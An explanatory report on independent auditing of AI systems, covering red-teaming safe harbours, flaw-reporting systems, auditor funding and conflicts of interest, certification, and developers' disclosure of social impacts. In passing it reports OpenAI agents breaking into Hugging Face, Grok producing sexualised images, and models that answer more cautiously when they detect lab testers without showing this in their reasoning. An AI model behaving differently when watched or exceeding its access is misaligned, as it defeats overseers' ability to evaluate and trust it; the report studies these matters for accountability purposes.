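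Lawsuits may cost the company more than regulators will. In November, several people sued over naked images that they say Grok made from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its IPO filing.

### Bans, lawsuits and other risks for researchers

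The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its count despite an unresolved legal dispute with X's owner, Elon Musk, who had sued it in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, adds that the US Secretary of State has sanctioned the Center's chief executive. A smaller group might have decided not to publish. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its own research into sexualised images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

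Account bans are a more common risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms of service prohibited much of what red teamers do, including attempts to get around safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and a company may also block their credit card and email address.

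Two American laws increase the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who circumvent technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt that tricks a chatbot, but the threat is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

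Longpre and colleagues report that researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as mild text prompts instead of offensive images, or by sharing findings only with close colleagues. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

Companies also change their products without notice. Outsiders can't retest the old version, so a company can say that it has fixed a problem or that the problem never existed. The best protection is to save complete conversations, along with the date, the version, the country and how the tester accessed the model, since it may behave differently on a website than through an API.

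### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues drafted two such promises for AI companies to make, one legal and one technical. Under the legal promise, the company agrees not to sue under either American law, waives any terms of service that forbid the research and, if somebody else sues, says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. Under the technical promise, which protects accounts, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offers an appeal when it suspends someone, and reinstates accounts it suspended wrongly.

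Researchers need a company to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts, because losing an account can end a study even without a lawsuit. The promises should also cover testing for everything the usage policy forbids, including hateful or discriminatory output, not just security holes.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, and each reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Such a promise offers little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

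In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-reporting programmes for others, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies could adopt instead of drafting their own promises. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended outputs as well as security. It protects a researcher only if the company being tested adopts it.

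American law has changed less. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only security research. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that laws should also explicitly protect research on bias, discrimination and harmful output.

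A company's permission cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Asking an image generator for sexual pictures of children may be a crime whatever the purpose, and Masnick and Bode report that police have arrested people who used Grok for this. The groups that counted Grok's images largely avoided the problem because other people had already generated the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. Only governments could authorise direct tests of whether a model produces such material.

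### Could a safe harbour shield misuse?

Companies write strict terms to deter people who want to do harm, some of whom would claim to be researchers. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could say they were testing the safeguards.

The proposed answer is to protect conduct, not job titles. Under the conditions that Longpre and colleagues set out, researchers must:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
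- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it and delete their copies.

Anyone who breaks these rules or the law loses the protection and has to justify their conduct if the company sues. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security work similarly excludes research done for extortion, and it uses common practice in the field to settle disputes about good faith.

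Judging researchers after they test is a good answer to the worry about lawsuits, but a weaker one to the worry about dangerous information, because by then the researchers already have it. For tests that involve such information, the proposal's other route seems better. A university or non-profit approves researchers in advance and gives them access keys that the company can trace, and the university or non-profit is responsible for any misuse. The worry about dangerous information has little force for bias tests, since sending a chatbot 2,000 ordinary questions about unpaid bills under different names doesn't teach anyone how to do harm.

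The 90-day rule also doesn't suit every case. It gives a company time to fix a flaw before others read about it and learn to exploit it. But Grok produced its 4.6 million images in public, in 11 days, so keeping quiet about the flaw would not have protected anyone.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone who can fix it

If a customer discovers that their energy supplier's chat assistant insults people who write in a certain dialect, the fault could lie in the supplier's instructions or in the underlying model. If it is in the model, other companies' products may have it too. In software security, someone who finds such a flaw tells the affected companies privately, often through a coordinating body, and they agree on when to publish. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the Stanford workshop that AI research has no comparable routine, and that it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw affects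 both a developer and its deployers.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms have 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's and Google's forms, and one of OpenAI's two, are for security vulnerabilities. Public databases of AI incidents accept reports of a wider range of problems in any company's product, but the people who run them can't fix those problems. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the flaw.

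FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms for reporting AI flaws with a single form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal. Otherwise, they fill in at least six fields, and the system produces a standard, machine-readable report. It then suggests recipients based on the affected model, and the reporter decides which developers, coordinators and databases should get the report.

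OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. But as of June 2026, only an early demonstration existed, and nobody had measured whether the shared format leads to more reports or faster fixes. The format also can't make a company act on the reports it receives.

Bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they report, could give outsiders a reason to test. Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts reports about any company's generative AI. Bounties for bias would need different rules from those for security flaws, which a single working attack can prove. A single rude reply is very weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a group, so a bias bounty should pay for a measured gap in how it treats different groups. Measuring that gap takes many queries, so the company would also need to offer free access or cover the cost.

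## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors?

Independent researchers can test a chatbot from an ordinary account, but they cannot demand to see the training records, and few can afford to repeat the work every quarter. Regular audits need organisations with permanent staff, a steady income and a way to get access. Taxpayers fund some of these organisations, donors fund others, and many earn fees from the companies they assess.

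### Public institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the largest public testers of advanced models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put its technical staff at more than 100 and its funding at £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. Both began by testing models from companies that agreed to give them access.

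That reliance on invitations may explain why people disagree about whether the British institute is a second or third party. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* classes it as a second party, alongside the network of outside testers OpenAI recruits. Under NIST's definition, it would be a third party, except perhaps when the British government is buying the model.

The EU AI Office doesn't need an invitation, because it is a regulator with legal powers to get access.

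A publicly funded institute does not have to please paying clients, but ministers still set its priorities. Brundage and colleagues note that governments often specialise in risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to one group of customers is unlikely to be a high priority for them.

### Non-profits and commercial firms

Most private organisations that test the most advanced models are small non-profits. METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce emphasises tests that use a model's internals, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, proposes how audits should be done. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that the whole field, including government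 institutes, employed only a few hundred people full-time. They reported that philanthropy and payments from AI companies generally fund this work.

The commercial market looks much bigger. The UK government counted more than 524 AI assurance companies in Britain, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thinks that contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But "assurance" is a broad label, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many firms could audit a large language model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and the work as largely ad hoc.

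Accounting firms bring experience of checking records and controls. EY's *AI assessments* (2025) lists three types of assessment, one of which covers how a company governs its AI internally. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. This is hard to dispute, although it suits a firm with a background in assurance. An accountant may not notice that a bias benchmark is too easy, while a machine-learning researcher may miss approval records that a company wrote after the event.

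### What an ISO certificate proves

Certification companies mostly audit management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to define which activities the management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong.

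The certifier's auditors first read the documents. They then interview staff and sample records to find out whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against it.

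Suppose the energy supplier obtains a certificate for the department that runs its chat assistant. The auditors may have confirmed that staff compare the replies to different groups every quarter and that a named manager reviews the results. But the standard sets no maximum gap between groups. If the supplier chose a pass mark of 80%, the assistant would pass with its score of 90% and the supplier would have nothing to correct, although the same score failed the 95% test described earlier. The certificate may also leave out other departments, so a buyer has to check which ones it covers.

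A certified routine is still useful, because a supplier that never measures the gap won't notice when an update makes it worse, but it can't replace a test of the assistant. Desai describes a new product from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) that tries to provide both. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents. The tests are repeated every quarter, which suits software that changes often much better than testing once a year.

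### When the audited company pays

Companies usually pay for their own audits and certificates. The standard warning about this arrangement is Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had refused to sign.

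Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditors will also start approving systems without proper scrutiny if they compete for contracts from the companies they assess. This bias can be unconscious. Banning fees that depend on the result, as the Illinois law does, helps only a little, because the auditor can still hope for next year's contract.

Small auditors are especially likely to depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is commonly treated as a threat to the firm's independence. If a firm audited only five AI developers and each paid the same, each would supply 20%. To get below 10%, the firm would need at least 11 equal clients, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could also take on clients outside frontier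 AI. The second option seems better, since raising the limit would leave auditors just as dependent on each client.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that accepts no fees still needs the developer to let it test the next model, and may soften its criticism to keep that access. Organisations with other work are freer to criticise. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, writes that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint the group but not threaten its existence.

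### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Evaluators' independence became a political argument in September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe.

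METR received much of the criticism after it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

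The two complaints, if anything, imply opposite mistakes. Someone with friends or family at a developer might be too lenient, while someone convinced that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might be too quick to see danger. Neither tie shows that METR got anything wrong. But the spokesperson addressed only the timing of one appointment, not how METR should staff its next investigation of OpenAI. A statement about funding doesn't settle that question either, because a family connection could matter even if nobody paid METR.

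AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to judge what models can do. That is a reasonable argument for hiring them, but not for letting them lead an audit of their former employer. Some alternatives look worse. Elon Musk, for example, suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would make every reviewer a competitor of the company under review.

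### Disclosure and distance

The simplest remedy for conflicts of interest is for auditors to list their clients, investments and former employers in a public register, so readers can decide how much to discount the findings. This costs little and would have made the argument over METR less of an exposé. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and most readers can't tell how far it affected a report.

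The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out independence conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control. The letter also calls on companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly organisation to have too much influence.

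These conditions would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work but not its audit fee, because the letter's minimum conditions don't include a ban on ordinary payments from the audited company. The Forum represents organisations that may depend on such payments, so the omission is perhaps unsurprising.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. It is meant to reduce bias from loyalty to a former employer or hope of a future job. In a field of a few hundred people, a long wait could also exclude many of those who know how the systems work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Restricting shares is difficult in practice because many AI experts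 received them as pay and found them hard to sell while their employers were private.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Auditors and the companies they audit depend less on each other's goodwill when a third party handles the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the present funding as brittle, since many assessors are small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they examine. It proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into.

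A levy of only 0.01% of revenue on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year. Cost estimates for a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) start at $1 million. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by regulators, by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and by insurers. Insurers have a strong incentive to seek accurate findings because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, they would probably be poor sponsors of many ethical audits, because some harms don't lead to insurance claims. For example, if a chat assistant mentions a hardship plan less often to one group, most of the people who miss out will never know.

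Paying auditors from a pooled fund does little good if companies can still choose lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each company. Auditors could no longer win business by being lenient, and would get more work only by staying accredited.

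The main weakness is that the fee structure is opt-in, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or the law make membership worth having. Assignment also has to account for skill, because a purely random draw could match a specialist in biological weapons with a tutoring product that needs testing for bias.

Evidence on how these payment models perform is scarce. In the best-known exception, an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, auditors of factory pollution reported more truthfully when they were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and checked through repeat measurements by others. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a smokestack reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about a company's safety culture. It is still stronger evidence for assigned auditors than anything the AI field has produced. In January 2026, Brundage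 and colleagues called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year, without endorsing a particular model. Meanwhile, the signatories of the White House accord are hiring their own auditors under its timetable.

### Checking the auditors

Enron's collapse led Congress to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and relied on the PCAOB to deter bad work.

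Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay enough to compete for experts, but a government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the first auditor found no serious problems and the second found several, the body would have reason to ask why. A public tracker would list each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, so outsiders could notice if a company kept changing auditors.

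The supervisor could itself fall under the influence of the industry or a government. To guard against this, the proposal gives it several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, and directors whom several governments can appoint and remove. The United States is unlikely to give foreign governments such a role at present, so the international part of the plan seems the least realistic.

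Under the plan, auditors would gain accreditation before starting work. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities. Californian law creates a registry of AI auditors, but a register mainly records who is in business unless somebody also tests their competence. Strict entry rules, however, favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited audit tasks, and would train academics to increase the supply of auditors.

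Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A small firm could be sued for far more than its fee if an unfavourable report drove down a developer's share price, so it might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The protection would have to be narrow, because auditors who can't be sued have less reason to be careful.

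The EU has started with the evaluators of models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 where the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they test, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Experts from 19 organisations took part in the workshop, suggesting clarifications and commenting on how to score financial and managerial independence. The report, published in October, gives the Office's current views, which may change.

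A scoring system would clarify what "adequately qualified" means in the EU's Code of Practice, but stricter scores would leave fewer suitable evaluators, so developers could more often use the Code's exception for those that find none. The Office could avoid this by publishing a list of evaluators that meet the standard, which would make it harder for a developer to claim to have found none.

### Public or private auditors?

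If private auditors need so much supervision, governments could do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), examined this choice by comparing nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They describe four kinds of auditor in idealised form:

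| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the issue | Through legal powers and security clearances |
| Private, appointed by a public body | Must do good work to be chosen again | Slowed by tendering | Specialised | Depends on clearance |
| Private, chosen by the company | Tempted to be lenient to be chosen again | Flexible | Specialised | Depends on clearance |
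| Internal | Serves the company's interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Full internal access |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies collect evidence together with the operators' staff but judge it on their own. Market structure also mattered, because a public body can keep up with a few large companies more easily than with thousands of small ones.

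Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to do the government's share. They show how existing regimes divide the work but didn't measure which regimes catch more problems. They also assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, which a supporter of private auditing might dispute.

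Under this division, a private firm could run the paired-prompt test on the energy supplier's assistant. Another reason to keep some distance between governments and ethical audits is that when a ministry decides which chatbot answers count as biased, it gains influence over what chatbots tell people about the ministry. China's tests, for example, combine checks for discrimination with political censorship.

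The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make US federal agencies less independent and less expert. It therefore wants private auditors to do the audits and Congress to secure a meaningful federal role in overseeing them. But the clearinghouse it proposes for assigning auditors would also be federal, and whoever controls it could send the strictest auditors to companies out of favour. Publishing the assignment rules and choosing partly at random among qualified auditors would make that harder.

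Governments can also pay for audits without carrying them out. The European think tank interface supports public grants to build up the assessment market. It points out that a car manufacturer can make its suppliers get certified, whereas a small company building on a large AI model usually can't negotiate the developer's terms. The energy supplier is in a similar position. It could commission an audit of its own assistant but probably couldn't make the developer give anyone access to the underlying model.

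### Which harms get an auditor?

An independent, well-funded auditor can still examine the wrong thing. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's audits of hiring tools as an example of a scope that was apparently too narrow to change much.

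In its earlier recommendations on assessments, CDT (2025) advises settling the goal first and then deciding how independent and how specific the assessment has to be. Specific questions make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they shouldn't crowd out broader inquiry. Auditors should also disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. For the energy supplier, settling the goal first would mean asking whether customers in difficulty get the help they need before deciding to count hardship plans.

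Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) summarises two further warnings from CDT. The industry can gain control of the people meant to check it, which is known as capture, and audit rules can become "regulatory moats", requirements that large companies can meet but smaller competitors can't. A $1 million audit would take 0.002% of revenue at a company with $50 billion a year, but 10% at one with $10 million. Bogen, who worked on responsible AI at Meta before founding CDT's AI Governance Lab, adds that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools.

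CDT also observes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. OpenAI, for instance, supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier labs. The AI Civil Rights Act would require audits for bias but, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, doesn't directly address who would audit the auditors. The VET AI Act would have NIST write detailed guidance for outside evaluators, which could fill part of that gap.

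Ethical audits may need a wider range of expertise than catastrophic-risk audits do. One expert quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game", and that evaluators need knowledge of the field as well as of AI. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, also notes that other assurance professions took decades to develop. Brundage and colleagues' paper is about safety and security, so their accreditation plan suggests endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and alignment. A scheme that covered ethics would also need endorsements in discrimination law, privacy and the care of children, and examiners who know those subjects.

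## How far is current practice from the proposals?

Most developers publish little about how their models affect people. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

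### What developers report about social impact

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that left the subject out got 0, and a vague assurance that the company checks for bias got 1. A concrete result with little about the method, such as a score on a named benchmark, got 2. A score of 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

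Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because the researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject. A paper on bias apparently doesn't lose points for omitting carbon emissions, whereas a developer's release report gets a zero for every subject it omits. But the developers' average may also be inflated. The study's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the 0.77 probably includes results that developers published later.

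Combining those quarterly figures into years, weighted by the number of models, gives these averages for five of the subjects:

| Release year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

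Reporting on environmental impact fell most. Newcomers that publish little may partly explain the decline, but established companies also reported less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Scores for bias reporting did rise to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter had only 11 models.

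In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulation requires them. Another called the environment a touchy subject that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. Toxic output gets more attention because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation.

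Ten anonymous interviews can't establish the motives of a whole industry, but they are consistent with the reporting figures. Developers reported energy use and emissions in 2022, so a lack of methods can't explain why most had stopped by 2025. A lack of methods more plausibly explains why developers have never reported well on privacy and labour, for which few reliable methods exist.

Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the study scores disclosure rather than quality, so a developer that fully documented a useless bias benchmark could get a 3. It also covers general models but not the products built on them, so it can't show whether companies like the energy supplier test their own assistants.

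### Why outsiders can't fill every gap

Outside researchers do much of the detailed work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study by querying a model. This method doesn't work for subjects on which the model's replies provide no evidence.

The gap is clearest for labour. Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8%) mentioned the people who label data or moderate content, and there were few outside studies of this work. To assess working conditions, a researcher would need to know how many people the developer or its contractors employed, in which countries, for which tasks and at what pay. Interviews with a few workers can expose abuses but can't show whether their conditions are typical.

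To estimate carbon emissions, outsiders need to know how much electricity the developer used and where. If training a model took 10 million kilowatt-hours, it would emit 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 5,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 500 grams. An outsider who knows the electricity use but not the location could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't disclose a data centre's postcode. Financial cost is also hard to estimate from outside, because customers see the price of a model but not what the developer spent on it. Checking claims about training data also requires the developer's records, except where someone can test whether a particular text was used.

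More funding for outside testers would improve the evidence on bias much more than the evidence on labour or energy, which requires making developers disclose the underlying figures. Reuel and colleagues suggest shared systems for reporting energy and computing use, which would also reduce the cost for small developers. Outside attention goes mainly to popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so people who use less prominent models get less independent information about them.

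A shortage of suitable tools is an older problem. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They collected the tools in 2022 and 2023, so the catalogue mostly predates the field's focus on generative AI. About half of the tools helped people set or manage standards, and about three in ten measured performance. Roughly 45 helped auditors discover which harms to investigate, about a dozen supported campaigns for change, and only two were for communicating results.

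Many of the "tools" for setting standards were statements of principle, and only 8% of that group included code or data. Practitioners often had to build their own software to collect evidence, and it broke whenever a website changed. One practitioner complained that companies usually give access only to auditors willing to say nice things about the technology. A journalist saw less need for inside access, arguing that it can be a trap because the company controls what the visitor sees.

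### What changed during 2026

Some evaluators get special access, but seldom to study ethics. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that developers had carried out with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this kind of work as of December 2025 under seven headings: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Evaluators' publications from 2026 show considerable progress in some of these areas.

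At the time of the survey, companies' system cards often mentioned outside evaluators without describing their methods, and Google DeepMind typically didn't name the evaluators. Some evaluators now publish detailed reports of their own. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report and an account of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, so readers no longer depend entirely on the developer's summary, at least for these companies and subjects.

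Access has improved most. In 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and early access rarely began more than a few weeks before a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The companies also gave METR the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. But the pilot involved only one evaluator and one kind of risk, that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

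Short deadlines and unreliable service made evaluations less rigorous. Evaluators often had only days or weeks to work, faced strict limits on the number of queries, and ran into technical faults hours into a test. Developers sometimes updated a model during the evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

More time and computing power would solve many of these problems, but models that react to the tester are harder to deal with. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they were told the user was. The models tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning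 that they have recognised the user. An auditor who tests a chatbot for bias should therefore avoid identifying themselves in the conversation.

Standardisation has advanced mainly in proposals. In 2025, nearly every evaluation took place under an individually negotiated, confidential contract. Evaluators and the EU's AI Office have since proposed common conditions, but Krywko found that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026.

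Monitoring is still far from continuous. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments covered systems at a single point in time, and that companies often changed their systems without having them reassessed. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports from both February and August 2026. Repeating the review is an improvement, but reviews six months apart can't catch a harmful update in the months between.

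The scope of assessments has widened from models towards companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals, and the 2026 pilot and the test of OpenAI's monitoring both went beyond a single model. The subject was still loss of control. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is broader and includes leaks of user data, non-consensual sexual images and emotional dependence on chatbots, although discrimination is not one of its main categories.

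Progress on scale and independence is mixed. Participation is voluntary, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic worked with outside testers more consistently than Meta, Mistral or xAI. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Google and Meta joined the 2026 pilot, which is an improvement, but all four participating companies could decline next time.

Evaluators have shown they can criticise a company that cooperates with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR published this conclusion even though Anthropic had supplied private material for the review. The conclusion doesn't mean the risk was high, but a reviewer who only wanted to please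 Anthropic would probably not have published it.

### What companies promise

Most companies that cooperate with evaluators have not committed to continuing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54%.

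External audit was one of the 65 criteria. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance with its own policy. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a review about once a year, which would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. OpenAI scored 50% for promising outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed the policy as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% for little more than references to outside expertise.

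On another criterion, all 12 companies scored zero. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

These scores describe promises, which may differ from conduct. Google and Meta gave METR much more in early 2026 than one would expect from their 10% scores, and a company can make a detailed promise and break it. But outsiders can hold a company to a written promise, and under the Illinois law it may give an auditor something to check. The policies also concern catastrophic risk, not bias.

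Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that study. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the new version required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had "significantly redacted" the report. Anthropic therefore partly decided whether it needed a review.

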